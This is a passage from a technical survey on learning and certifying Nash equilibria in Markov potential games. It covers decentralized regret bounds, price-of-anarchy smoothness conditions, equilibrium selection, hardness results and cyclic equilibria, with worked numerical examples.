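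Guo and colleagues' sequential maximum improvement changes one player's policy in one state per round. Each step takes less computation than a full best response in Nash coordinate ascent, but the guarantee is weaker. Without the bonus for randomising, a look-ahead gain of h raises that player's value from a uniformly random start by at least h/|S|, while the best response could gain up to h/(1 − γ). By the argument above, the Nash regret is then at most (R/T + α)|S|/(1 − γ). With 20 states and γ = 0.9, the factor |S|/(1 − γ) is 200, so an α of 0.01 adds up to 2 to the regret instead of 0.01.

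Guo and colleagues include the bonus and bound the regret in terms of the total distance the policies travel. Their analysis assumes exact look-ahead values. With estimated values, the program also needs an error margin like the one derived at the start of this section.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

In the least favourable setting, players observe only the state and their own payoffs, and nobody tells them when to update. Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, let each player adjust value estimates quickly and policies slowly, so the estimates can catch up with the current policies. This has much the same effect as freezing the policies while sampling. They prove that Φ rises except near approximate equilibria, but their result holds only in the limit and gives no convergence rate.

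*High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) gives bounds for a finite run that hold with high probability, not just on average over many runs. If players hold their policies fixed while collecting samples, the bound on Nash regret falls as T^{−1/4}. If each player updates after every step, and only in the state just visited, it falls as T^{−2/15}. Ignoring constants, bringing the decaying part of the bound down to 0.1 takes T = 10,000 in the first case and about 32 million in the second.

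Neither bound contains the mismatch coefficient, which can grow with the number of states. But both have parts that do not shrink with T. These come from α, any systematic error in the estimates, and how strongly one player's action affects the transitions. The last part can be small in a large congestion game, where one driver barely changes the traffic. In a turn-based game, a single player's action can determine the next state, so the guarantee may be weak.

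The table shows how the complexity of each method grows as ε shrinks. It does not compare total complexity, because the units differ and it leaves out constants, logarithms and the parts of Etesami's bounds that do not shrink.

| Method | Information | Growth | Cost of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash coordinate ascent | sampled episodes | 1/ε³ | 8 times |
| Simultaneous gradients, Leonardos and colleagues | exact gradients | 1/ε² | 4 times |
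| Simultaneous gradients, Leonardos and colleagues | sampled gradients | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Simultaneous natural gradients, Sun and colleagues | exact values, positive gap | 1/ε | 2 times |
| Average-reward gradients, Cheng and colleagues | sampled gradients | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| Natural gradients with fixed policies during sampling, Etesami | own payoffs | 1/ε⁴ | 16 times |
| Natural gradients updated at every step, Etesami | own payoffs | 1/ε^7.5 | 181 times |

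### Players with separate state chains

Learning becomes easier in the games with separate local states described earlier. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* studies such games when players receive only noisy observations of their own local states. A player's best policy may then depend on its full history of observations and actions. The paper assumes that old information fades, so each new action and observation shrinks the difference between two beliefs about the state by a factor of at least 1 − ρ.

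Players can then base their choices on a short window of recent history. If ρ is 0.5, seven further actions and observations reduce any initial disagreement to below 1%. With two possible observations and two actions, each player has 32,768 such windows. Seven more steps reduce the disagreement by another factor of 100 but multiply the number of windows by 16,384. The game played over these windows nearly has a potential, and the players reach an ε-Nash equilibrium without communicating. The resources required grow quasi-polynomially, which is slightly faster than any polynomial, but not exponentially with the number of players.

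*Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (Etesami, 2026) does not assume a potential function. Players see their own local states exactly but don't know their own transition probabilities, so each player estimates them while playing. Rewards can depend on everyone's states and actions in any way. With high probability, each player's average regret falls as T^{−1/2}, and the bound depends on the sizes of the local state spaces, not on the number of joint states.

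This regret is weaker than Nash regret because it compares the whole run with one fixed policy. Suppose two players play matching pennies for stakes of 1 and cycle through the four combinations of actions. Each wins half the time and would do the same by always playing one action, so the regret is 0. But in every round the loser could have gained 2 by switching, so the Nash regret is 2. Low regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing to one policy before the run. Etesami proves convergence to an ε-Nash equilibrium only under an extra stability condition, and without a rate.

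### Sampling a large population

*Learning Approximate Nash Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent RL via Mean-Field Subsampling* (Anand and Karmarkar, 2026) uses alternating best responses in a game with one coordinator and n identical local agents, where the coordinator can observe only k of the agents at each step. The coordinator and the agents share one reward, so their common value is a potential. The method learns a near-best policy for the coordinator, then a near-best policy that all local agents share, and repeats.

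An average over k randomly chosen agents differs from the average over all n by an amount of order 1/√k, and the method reaches an equilibrium with an error of that order, up to logarithmic factors. The error does not depend on n, so observing 100 agents gives roughly the same accuracy in a population of a thousand as in one of a million. According to the paper, if k is of order log n, the number of samples grows only as a power of log n. However, the equilibrium is imprecise when k is that small. For a million agents, log n is about 14 and 1/√14 is about 0.27, whereas an error of order 0.01 requires observing about 10,000 agents.

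## Checking the result and judging its quality

### Certifying ε

Estimation errors, rounding and programming mistakes can all make a procedure stop in the wrong place, so the joint policy it returns is worth checking. For each player, the check fixes the other players' policies, solves the resulting decision problem to find the player's best attainable value, and subtracts the player's current value. The largest difference over all players is the smallest ε for which the joint policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium. The check works regardless of how the procedure found the policy, and it doesn't require the game to have a potential.

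Other people can verify the result with less work if they have, for each player i, a list of numbers W satisfying W(s) ≥ r_i(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) W(s′) for every state and every action of that player, given the others' policies. These inequalities are the constraints of the earlier linear program for one-player problems, so player i cannot get more than W(s) from any state s. The check then takes only one linear solve per player and one pass through the inequalities. If rounding breaks some inequalities by up to δ, adding δ/(1 − γ) to every entry of W restores them. A best response found by reinforcement learning can't replace W, because it gives only a lower bound on the possible gain.

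The size of ε means little without a scale. With rewards between 0 and 1, a gain of 0.1 is 5% of the largest possible value at γ = 0.5 but only 0.1% at γ = 0.99. In a 2022 preprint, Chen and colleagues use a relative measure that requires each player's value to be at least 1 − ε times the value of a best response. The printed definition puts the factor on the wrong side, but the proof uses this version. This ratio changes when a constant is added to every reward. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value, so a player who could improve from 1 to 2 can now improve from 101 to 102. To avoid this, we can divide the gain by the difference between the player's best and worst values against the others' policies, which requires solving one more decision problem per player.

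### Starting states and single switches

In the keep-or-send game from the first section, suppose player 1 keeps and player 2 sends. If play starts in state 1, it stays there, so player 2's policy has no effect. Player 1 gets 4 by keeping and would get 0 by sending, so the joint policy is an exact equilibrium from this start. If play starts in state 2, player 2 gets 0 by sending and would get 4 by keeping, so ε is 4. With a uniformly random start, ε is 2.

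Solving a player's decision problem gives the gain from every starting state, so a program should report the largest gain as well as the average. If a player can gain ε on average over a starting distribution ρ, the average gain under another distribution μ can be as large as ε times the largest ratio μ(s)/ρ(s). *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026) tests each player's gain from a single initial state, so its test would accept the joint policy above if play started in state 1. Chen and colleagues assume that play visits every state with positive probability under every policy, which rules out this case.

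Testing one switch at a time can miss a profitable deviation even with the right starting state. Suppose a player controls two states, and γ is 0.9. In state 1 the player can quit, which ends the game with no reward, or go on to state 2. In state 2 the player can quit or take a prize of 10, which also ends the game. If the player's policy is to quit in both states and play starts in state 1, neither single switch gains anything, because going on leads to a state where the player quits, and taking the prize has no effect if play never reaches state 2. Switching both actions gains 9. A search over single switches would therefore certify an exact equilibrium when the true ε is 9.

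Measuring each switch from the state where it happens would reveal the prize, but it can still understate ε. Suppose the player moves around a ring of 100 states with γ = 0.99 and could earn an extra 0.01 in each state by switching actions. A single switch earns the extra reward once per lap, which is worth about 0.016, while all 100 switches together are worth 1. Solving the full decision problem avoids both errors.

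### Which equilibrium the procedure finds

An endpoint certified as stable may still be a poor outcome for the players. The one-shot game below, from *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games* (Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2024), has two pure equilibria. It has the same payoffs and potential as state 0 in the earlier example of players who broadly want the same thing. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, the column player's payoff, and then the potential.

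| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 5, 2 (Φ = 4) | −1, −2 (Φ = 0) |
| Row plays B | −5, −4 (Φ = −6) | 1, 4 (Φ = 2) |

If the row player starts with A and the column player with B, either can gain by switching. The game ends at (B, B) if the row player moves first and at (A, A) if the column player does. The potential and the total payoff are both higher at (A, A).

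That agreement is a coincidence. Suppose each player also receives 10 whenever the other plays B. No player controls their own bonus, so incentives and the potential stay the same. But (B, B) now pays 11 and 14, while (A, A) still pays 5 and 2. A method that maximises the potential would still choose (A, A), the much worse equilibrium for both players. The stay-or-pass game showed that a log potential can have the same fault.

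### Price of anarchy and smoothness

The price of anarchy measures how bad an equilibrium can be. In a Markov game where players maximize value, it is the total value at the worst equilibrium divided by the largest total that any joint policy achieves. A ratio of 1 means that every equilibrium achieves this largest total. When players minimize cost instead, the ratio is usually the total cost at the worst equilibrium divided by the minimum total cost. For example, *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) cites the result that in congestion games where each resource's cost is a straight-line function of its number of users, the total cost at equilibrium is at most 5/2 times the minimum.

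The standard way to bound the price of anarchy is a condition called smoothness. Let V(π) be the sum of all players' values. Chen and colleagues call a Markov game (α, β)-smooth if, for all joint policies π and π* and every starting state,

Σ_i V_i(π*_i, π_−i) ≥ α V(π*) − β V(π).

The left side adds up what each player would get by switching alone to their part of π*. If π is an equilibrium, no such switch helps, so the left side is at most V(π). Rearranging gives V(π) ≥ α/(1 + β) · V(π*), and taking π* to be the best joint policy bounds the price of anarchy. For approximate equilibria in the relative sense above, the bound is (1 − ε)α/(1 + (1 − ε)β).

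In the earlier coordination game with γ = 0.9, suppose both players receive 2 at each step for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. If π is a mismatch and π* is matching on A, only one player's switch produces a match, so α can be at most 1/2. If π is matching on B, neither player gains by switching to A alone, so β must be at least 2α. The values α = 1/2 and β = 1 satisfy the condition for every pair of policies and guarantee that every equilibrium achieves at least 1/4 of the optimum. The worst equilibrium, in which both players randomise, achieves 1/3, and matching on B achieves 1/2.

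Measuring one player's rewards in different units can change how a sum of values ranks outcomes, but a log potential does not depend on units. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (2026) gives a version of the smoothness condition for one-shot games that uses a weighted product of payoffs, W. The condition is ∏ᵢ uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ)^(wᵢ) ≥ W(s′)^λ W(s)^(1−λ)/Λ, where uᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ) is player i's payoff when only that player switches from s to s′, and wᵢ is that player's weight. Every equilibrium then achieves at least Λ^(−1/λ) of the largest product. We can apply this to a Markov game by treating each pure policy as one action. In the stay-or-pass game with equal weights of 1/2, the condition holds with λ = 1 and Λ = 4/3, which guarantees 75% of the best product. The worse equilibrium achieves 90%.

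### Bounds for Markov games

The smoothness condition for Markov games is hard to check because it involves values under every pair of joint policies. Chen and colleagues therefore give separate conditions on rewards and transitions that together imply it. The transition condition requires that when one player switches from π to π*, the discounted visits to each state are at least κ times those under π* minus ν times those under π. As printed, the condition must hold for every reward vector, including negative ones, so the inequality becomes an equality that few games satisfy. The proof needs it only for non-negative rewards. Even then, if players can reach a state only when two of them change policy together, κ must be 0 and the bound is useless.

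The preprint also bounds how many policies in a run can be poor, for Markov potential games in which the potential is positive and never exceeds the total value. In each round, the player with the largest gain switches to a best response. If a policy's total value is below α/((1 + β)(1 + σ)) of the optimum, for some chosen σ > 0, smoothness implies that some player can gain at least σ(1 + β)/N times the total value, where N is the number of players. The potential then grows by a factor of at least 1 + σ(1 + β)/N, which can't happen often. With ten players, β = 1, σ = 1/2 and a potential that can grow at most a hundredfold, no more than 48 policies in the run fall below α/3 of the optimum. These poor policies can come at any time, since an improvement by one player can lower the total. A similar bound covers the preprint's training procedure, in which each player approximates a best response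 with natural-gradient updates. The 2026 article by Chen and colleagues also uses smoothness to prove the guarantees mentioned earlier, which again hold only in Markov potential games.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, found a class of games in which it is enough to check immediate rewards. These are games with separate state chains, as described earlier, in which players choose actions from their own local states alone and the game lasts a fixed number of steps. Let v(s, a) be the immediate welfare. At every step and for every two combinations of states and actions, (s, a) and (s*, a*), the condition is

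Σ_i [r_i(s, a) − r_i(s*_i, s_−i, a*_i, a_−i)] ≤ (1 + μ)v(s, a) − λv(s*, a*).

Every equilibrium then achieves at least λ/(1 + μ) of the optimum. If the players' possible gains from changing policy add up to ε, the guarantee falls by ε/(1 + μ). The proof works because a player who changes policy doesn't affect where the others go, so the one-step inequalities can be averaged over both sets of paths. The optimum in this bound is the best that players can do with local information, and a coordinator who sees every state might do better.

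Their paper also studies robots that cover valuable sites. If each robot's reward is the value that would go uncovered without it, the condition holds with λ = μ = 1, so an equilibrium covers at least half the maximum possible value. This bound is tight. Suppose robot 1 can cover site X or site Y, each worth 1, while robot 2 can cover X or stay idle. If robot 1 covers X and robot 2 stays idle, neither gains by switching, because robot 1 would still earn 1 at Y and robot 2 would earn nothing at X, which robot 1 already covers. This equilibrium covers a value of 1, but the robots would cover 2 if robot 1 chose Y and robot 2 chose X.

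Bounding the price of anarchy at each step separately is not enough, because it can be worse over the whole game than at any single step. Zhang and colleagues give a game in which two players choose A or B once, and this choice determines their positions for two further steps. The worst equilibrium achieves 1/2 of the optimum in the first of these steps and all of it in the second. Over the whole game, both players receive 2 if both choose A, 4 if both choose B, and 1 otherwise. When each plays A with probability 3/4, neither can gain by switching, and each expects 1.75, which is 7/16 of the optimum.

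All these bounds apply at an equilibrium or to a process that makes progress towards one. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) shows that smoothness alone gives no useful guarantee if best responses cycle.

### When best response gets stuck

Krishnan K.S., Le Cadre and Bušić (2026), in *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization*, give a small example of a poor equilibrium. Two players choose numbers x_1 and x_2 between −100 and 100, and both receive

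5 − |x_1 + x_2| − 0.1(x_1² + x_2²).

The best outcome is (0, 0), which has a payoff of 5. If player 1 starts at 4, player 2's best response is −4, and neither player can then gain by moving alone. Player 1 would gain 0.8 per unit by moving towards zero but would lose 1 per unit because the numbers no longer cancel. The players therefore stay at (4, −4) and receive 1.8. They would also stay at any other point (x, −x) with x between −5 and 5, and the payoff at (5, −5) is 0.

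The easiest way to find a better equilibrium is to run the procedure from many random starts, certify each endpoint and keep the best. If each run has a 5% chance of reaching the best equilibrium, 90 runs have a 99% chance of finding it, but nobody knows the chance per run in advance. Random starts can do much better than the worst case. *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent Without Regret in Potential Games* proves that in one class of 2 × 2 potential games, the average outcome of gradient descent is within a factor of two of the optimum.

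Kiremitci and colleagues sample joint policies directly, so they don't need a potential. In each phase, every player picks a pure policy at random, estimates their own value and the value of a best response, and sends one bit. A player who could gain more than a tolerance by switching to a best response always sends 0. Otherwise the player sends 1 with a probability that rises with their value. The joint policy that most often gets a 1 from everyone is the best equilibrium by the chosen measure of welfare, which may be a sum or a product of values. The drawback is that the number of phases in the paper's guarantee grows with the square of the number of joint policies. With two players, ten states and two actions, there are about a million joint policies, so a given one comes up about once in a million phases.

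In log-linear learning, one random player at a time chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βU), where U is the payoff from that action and a larger β makes mistakes rarer. In a potential game, the long-run frequency of each joint action is proportional to exp(βΦ). In the game of Maddux and colleagues, the players spend 87% of the time at (A, A) if β = 1 and 98% if β = 2. But a larger β makes it harder to leave (B, B). When the row player gets a turn there, the chance of switching to A is 1.8% at β = 2 and about 1 in 22,000 at β = 5.

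Maddux and colleagues prove the first bound on the running time for general potential games. It is polynomial in 1/ε but exponential in the number of players, which is unavoidable because maximising a potential is NP-hard. The bound is also very loose. With five players, four actions each, ε = 0.1 and a gap of 0.2 between the best and second-best potential, it exceeds 10⁹⁶ rounds for a game with only 1,024 joint choices.

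*Logit-Q Learning in Markov Games* (Sayin and Unlu, 2022) extends the method to Markov games in which all players receive the same rewards. The players treat each state as a one-shot game whose payoffs are the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. They hold these payoffs fixed during each round while using log-linear learning in each state, then update the values. With longer and longer rounds, the values converge to the social optimum. Each player must observe the others' actions and store a payoff for every joint action, or 1,024 payoffs per state for ten players with two actions each. If a coordinator is available, it is simpler to solve the shared problem as a single decision process.

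The method also works with a log potential when each player controls one state. A player then picks each action with probability proportional to V_i^β, and the long-run frequency of a joint policy is proportional to (r_1 r_2 ⋯ r_n / D)^β. In the stay-or-pass game, this distribution favours the worse equilibrium.

**Smoothing the objective.** In the example of Krishnan K.S. and colleagues, the players get stuck because |x_1 + x_2| has a kink. They prove that if the shared part of the payoff is concave and differentiable, every equilibrium maximises the potential. Adding a small strictly concave term makes the maximiser unique, and best responses then converge to it. We could smooth the kink by replacing |z| with z²/0.2 + 0.05 whenever |z| is below 0.1, which changes no payoff by more than 0.05. Best responses from (4, −4) then move towards (0, 0), but each one reduces the distance by about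 2%, so halving it takes 35 moves.

Their own method, minorisation-maximisation, moves all players together. In each round a coordinator maximises Φ(x) − β‖x − x(k)‖², where x(k) is the current joint choice and β now sets the penalty for moving far from it. The potential can't fall, because the players can always stay at x(k). With β = 0.1 the players go from (4, −4) to (2, −2) and then (1, −1), and their payoff rises from 1.8 to 4.2 and then 4.8.

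The method requires a concave potential. If the potential has several maximisers, adding a strictly concave term selects one and makes convergence exponentially fast, but the endpoint may then be only an ε-equilibrium of the original game. For example, subtracting 0.1(x_1² + x_2²) from a shared payoff whose only maximiser is (3, 4) guarantees ε = 0.1 × (3² + 4²) = 2.5.

Potentials of Markov games are usually not concave in the players' policies. In the coordination game above, suppose both players play B, which is worth 10 to each, and matching on A is worth 20. With β = 10, the penalty for moving both players to A is 20, so they stay at B. With β = 4, the penalty is 8, and they can move to A. But the coordinator has to search over joint policies in every round to find such a move, which improvement steps were meant to avoid.

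## Games in which improvement goes in circles, and what to compute instead

The keep-or-send game from the first section has no pure equilibrium, so improvement steps among its pure policies never end. Player 1 chooses in state 1, player 2 chooses in state 2, and γ is 3/4. Each row of the table shows a joint policy and the only switch that benefits the player making it. Each switch leads to the joint policy in the next row, and the last leads back to the first row.

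| Player 1, player 2 | Switch | Mover's value from their own state | Mover's value from a random start |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep, send | player 2 to keep | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| keep, keep | player 1 to send | 4 to 9 | 8 to 10.5 |
| send, keep | player 2 to send | 4 to 5.14 | 5 to 6 |
| send, send | player 1 to keep | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3.5 |

No function of the joint policy can rise at all four steps, because the loop ends at the joint policy where it began. The game therefore has no exact, weighted, ordinal or log potential. No function rises with every best response either, because each player has just two pure policies and every switch in the table is a best response. The gains from a random start add up to 9, so no function can track all four with an error below 2.25.

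The earlier loops between two opposed players came from switching both players at once, and computing a full best response for one of them fixed this. That fix doesn't work here because the loop consists of full best responses. Changing the order of play or picking switches at random doesn't help either, because each joint policy has only one improving switch.

Requiring a minimum gain stops the loop. With a random start and a threshold just above 1, player 2 does not make the third switch, and the run ends at "send, keep", a 1-Nash equilibrium. From a random start, player 1 gets 10.5 there and player 2 gets 5, while each gets 4.67 in the exact equilibrium, in which player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 with probability 5/12.

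Small steps among randomised policies don't find the exact equilibrium. Player 1 gains by sending more often when player 2 sends with probability below 5/12, and player 2 gains by sending more often when player 1 sends with probability above 2/3. If both follow their gradients, their probabilities circle the equilibrium. At the equilibrium each player's value doesn't depend on their own probability, so no gradient pulls the probabilities inwards, and with a fixed step size they drift slowly outwards.

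### Rewards in other players' states

The log potential exists if each player controls one state and earns rewards only there, and all players' rewards have the same sign. The keep-or-send game fails only the second condition. Jin and colleagues prove that without this condition, even an approximate stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find. Their proof shows how to build a game that carries out a computation.

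The hardness proof starts from a generalised circuit, a collection of gates that add, multiply by a constant, compare or copy numbers between 0 and 1. The wires may form loops, so a gate's output can affect its own input. The task is to assign a number to every wire so that each gate is correct to within ε. Such an assignment always exists, but Aviad Rubinstein proved that finding one is PPAD-hard for some small constant ε. In the game, each number is the probability that some player takes their first action. For each gate, a small group of players called a gadget forces the numbers to obey it.

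The "equal" gadget copies a number x from a player called *in* to a player called *out*, with the help of a player called *aux*. Here is a simplified version:

- Aux chooses whether the game moves to in's state or out's state, and earns a reward if the player there takes their first action.
- Out's first action leads to a long path of empty states without rewards. The second action leads, after a similar path, to aux's state.
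- Out loses 1/4 if aux then moves to in's state and gains 1/4 if aux moves to out's state.

Let y be the probability that out takes the first action. If y < x, aux earns more by moving to in's state. Out's second action then leads to a loss, so out always takes the first action and y = 1, a contradiction. If y > x, aux moves to out's state. Out then does better with its second action, so y = 0, again a contradiction. Therefore y = x, where aux is indifferent and can randomise so that out is indifferent too.

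If x lies strictly between 0 and 1 and both players use pure policies, their policy changes cycle as in the keep-or-send game. When out takes the first action, aux prefers out's state, so out switches to the second action. Aux then prefers in's state, so out switches back. The gadget works because the only equilibrium is at the right mixture.

The empty paths keep the gadgets from interfering with each other. Without them, aux's incentives would also depend on what happens after in or out has acted, and values would not be close enough to linear for the copy to be accurate. Jin and colleagues use about 4/(1 − γ) · ln(1/ε) empty states, or 37 for γ = 1/2 and ε = 0.01. A path of that length discounts any later reward by a factor of 2⁻³⁷. In the simplified gadget, this also shrinks out's incentive, so the players must be very close to equilibrium before the copy is reliable.

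In the full construction, each player has nonzero rewards in at most four states, including their own. Some of these rewards are negative, but adding a large enough constant to a player's reward in every state makes them all non-negative without changing any incentive. Non-negative rewards alone therefore don't make the problem easier, though the player then earns in every state rather than in at most four.

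### Rewards of both signs

Suppose now that players receive rewards only in their own states, and that these rewards are positive for some players and negative for others. Let γ be 0.9. Player A receives 1 whenever the game visits state A, and player B loses 1 whenever it visits state B. In state A, player A can send the game to state B or onto a detour that returns to state A after three steps. In state B, player B can send the game to state A or onto a detour that returns to state B after four steps. The detour states have no choices and no rewards.

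1. If each sends the game to the other, B loses 5.26 in total. The detour reduces this to 2.91, so B takes it.
2. The game now never comes back to A, who receives only 1. A's detour is worth 3.69, so A takes it.
3. With A on the detour, B can get rid of the game for good by sending it to A. This reduces B's loss from 2.91 to 1.
4. A can now get the game back after two steps by sending it to B, which raises A's value from 3.69 to 5.26. This returns the players to the first joint policy.

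The loop covers all four pure joint policies, so this game has no pure equilibrium. A wants the game to return quickly and B wants it to stay away, and no potential function can increase with every improvement by either player.

Jin and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game has a pure equilibrium is NP-hard. Their proof uses Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The example above extends to a short argument of the same kind, in which a network of n states replaces B. The player in each state loses 1 per visit and can send the game along the network's links or straight to A. The player at A can send the game to one particular state s of the network or take a detour of n + 1 steps. The player at s also has a private detour of n + 2 steps.

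Suppose A sends the game to s in a pure equilibrium. If the game returns to s by any route other than the private detour, it does so within n + 1 steps, and the player at s would prefer the detour. If the player at s takes the detour, or if the game never returns to s, it never returns to A either, and A would prefer A's own detour. So A must take its own detour in any pure equilibrium. Every player in the network can then keep the game from returning to them by sending it to A, so no route inside the network loops. A stays on the detour only if the trip through the network also takes n + 1 steps, which requires visiting all n states.

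A pure equilibrium therefore exists exactly when the network contains a route from s that visits every state once. Deciding whether such a route exists is a classic NP-complete problem. The two-player example is the case where the network has two states and B can't reach the second. All of these games still have a stationary equilibrium in randomised policies.

### Two players who control many states

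The remaining condition is that each player controls a single state. The hardness proof of Jin and colleagues needs a new player for every gadget, but Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) prove in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that two players are enough for hardness, for some constant ε and γ = 1/2.

The difficulty in their proof is dividing the gadget roles between the two players. If one player has the role *aux* in one gadget and *out* in the next, the rewards needed in the first gadget can distort that player's choices in the second. Daskalakis and colleagues rewire the circuit until its gates can be assigned to the two players without such conflicts. Hansen and Nie avoid most of this work by starting from a simpler problem, Pure-Circuit, in which wires carry 0, 1 or an undefined value. Pure-Circuit stays hard even when the nodes split into two groups and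 wires run only between the groups, so each player can take one group.

Hansen and Nie's proof that the two-player problem is in PPAD also suggests using Lemke's algorithm, a pivoting procedure related to the simplex method. In principle, it can find an exact stationary equilibrium of a two-player turn-based game. It can take exponentially many pivots in bad cases, but unlike improvement steps, it can reach a randomised equilibrium.

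Daskalakis and colleagues prove hardness for a constant ε when the policy must be an approximate equilibrium from every starting state. If the gains from deviating are instead averaged over a random starting state, an error at one of the S states adds only about 1/S to the average, so an approximate equilibrium can be wrong at a constant fraction of the gates in the circuit that the game encodes. Their unconditional result for averaged equilibria therefore needs an ε of order 1/S. For a constant ε, they assume the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which says that a circuit remains hard to solve even if a small constant fraction of its gates may fail.

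In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of this conjecture, listed in *OpenAI Math Collection* as *A quasilinear PCP theorem for PPAD*. The catalogue notes that its manuscripts are at different stages of verification. The announced result is a stronger form of the conjecture, in which the circuit that tolerates failures is only slightly larger than the original. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) shows that several versions of the conjecture, for generalised circuits and for Pure-Circuit, are equivalent. If the proof is correct, results that assume any of these versions therefore hold unconditionally, but for now they remain conditional. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (Panageas, Shein and colleagues, 2026) mentions OpenAI's proof but still assumes the conjecture.

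If the proof is correct, it would rule out one possible way around the hardness of finding equilibria in Markov games, which is to accept a constant average error. It wouldn't give a specific value for that constant, because Hansen and Nie's explicit threshold applies to equilibria from every starting state. None of these results rules out a fast method for a much larger error, such as 0.1, or affects games that have a suitable potential.

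Finding an equilibrium with particular payoffs is hard in a different way. *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (Asadi, Brice and Thejaswini, 2025) studies turn-based games with payoffs only at the end. Deciding whether some stationary equilibrium gives every player a payoff within a given range is NP-hard, even if the payoff bounds and the equilibrium condition may both be off by ε. The paper also constructs a five-player game in which every exact equilibrium with payoffs in the range uses double-exponentially small probabilities. A program would have to store these as floating-point numbers, because writing them out would take exponentially many digits.

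### Signs of failure in a run

The clearest sign of cycling is a repeated joint policy. If every step in between was a true improvement, the game has no potential of any kind. To detect repeats, a program can store a 64-bit fingerprint of each joint policy it visits, which takes 8 megabytes for a million steps, and compare the full policies when two fingerprints match. A repeat also means that the run will never end if a fixed rule chooses the next switch, but a run with random choices may still escape.

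Before drawing either conclusion, the program should recompute the gains on the loop with exact values. A rounding error or a noisy estimate can cause a repeat in a game that has a potential, as in the stay-or-pass game.

Randomised policies seldom repeat exactly, so gains are a better guide for them. In a game with an additive potential, the total gain over a run can't exceed the potential's range, which is at most 24 for two players with rewards between 0 and 3 and γ = 3/4. The keep-or-send loop adds 9 per lap, so its total passes 24 at the twelfth step, which proves that the game has no additive potential. For a log potential, the program adds up the logarithms of the factors by which values rise and compares the total with the range given earlier. With either potential, large gains must become rare as the run goes on, while in a loop the same gains recur.

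A program that computes a candidate potential will also detect any decrease in it. Suppose someone overlooks the rewards in the other player's state and applies the log potential to the keep-or-send game. At "keep, keep" both own-state rewards are 1 and the determinant is 1/16, so Φ is log 16. If Player 1 switches to sending, their value rises from 4 to 9, but their reward in state 1 becomes 0, so Φ drops to minus infinity.

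When this happens, the first thing to check is whether more than one player changed policy in that step, since simultaneous moves can lower the value of a valid potential function. If only one player moved, the next thing to check is whether the rewards meet the required conditions.

Some potential games need exponentially many improvement steps, so a long run is not a sign of failure. A run that stops does not prove that a potential exists, since a different start or order of moves may still loop.

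If a run loops, the easiest remedy is to choose the player and the switch at random, as advised earlier. This works in games where every joint policy has some improvement path to an equilibrium, even if other paths go in circles. If the program keeps returning to the same set of joint policies, it can certify each one and return the one with the smallest ε, which in the keep-or-send game is "send, keep". To get closer to an exact equilibrium, we have to look for a different kind of solution.

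### Policies that change over time

Stationary policies cause the difficulty in turn-based games. If players may use a different rule at each time step, we can work backwards from a distant final step. At each step, the player who controls each state picks the action with the best look-ahead value, using the values already computed for the following step. The computation cannot cycle because those values no longer change.

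For an error of at most ε, the calculation has to start far enough in the future that later rewards contribute less than ε. In the keep-or-send game, values are between 0 and 12, and 12 × 0.75²⁵ is about 0.009, so 25 steps are enough for ε = 0.01. With two states and two actions in each, that takes 100 look-aheads. Jin and colleagues prove that this gives a polynomial-time method for all turn-based games as long as 1/(1 − γ) is not exponentially large. The players have to share a clock and store a separate rule for every step.

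Working backwards from the end of the keep-or-send game, both players keep in the last step. In the step before it only player 1 sends, then both send, then only player 2 sends, and then both keep for two steps, after which the pattern repeats. This is the order of the improvement loop, except that the joint policy in which both keep is used twice. Because the pattern repeats, the players don't need 25 separate rules and can follow this five-step cycle of joint policies for ever. The table shows the limiting values.

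| Phase | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's value from states 1 and 2 | Player 2's value from states 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | send | keep | 6.10, 9.10 | 6.28, 4.28 |
| 2 | keep | keep | 5.19, 8.13 | 2.62, 4.37 |
| 3 | keep | keep | 5.59, 6.84 | 3.49, 4.49 |
| 4 | keep | send | 6.12, 5.12 | 4.66, 4.66 |
| 5 | send | send | 6.82, 4.57 | 6.21, 4.71 |

After phase 5 the players return to phase 1. Neither player can gain by deviating in any phase. The smallest margin is for player 1 in state 1 in phase 2, where keeping is worth 1 + 3/4 × 5.59 = 5.19 and sending is worth 3/4 × 6.84 = 5.13. The cycle is therefore an exact equilibrium in pure policies, although the game has no pure stationary equilibrium. If play starts in phase 1, both players get more from either state than in the stationary equilibrium, which is worth 4 and 5.33 to player 1 and 5.33 and 4 to player 2.

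Zinkevich and colleagues call such a policy a cyclic equilibrium and find it by value iteration, which is the same backward calculation without a fixed end. The program compares the latest values with those of earlier rounds and picks the closest match. If the values k rounds apart differ by at most ε, the cycle of the last k policies, played in reverse order of computation, is an equilibrium to within εγ/(1 − γᵏ). For the five-phase cycle this is just under ε. They prove that this method finds an exact cyclic equilibrium after finitely many rounds in every turn-based game that has two states, two actions and deterministic moves but no pure stationary equilibrium.

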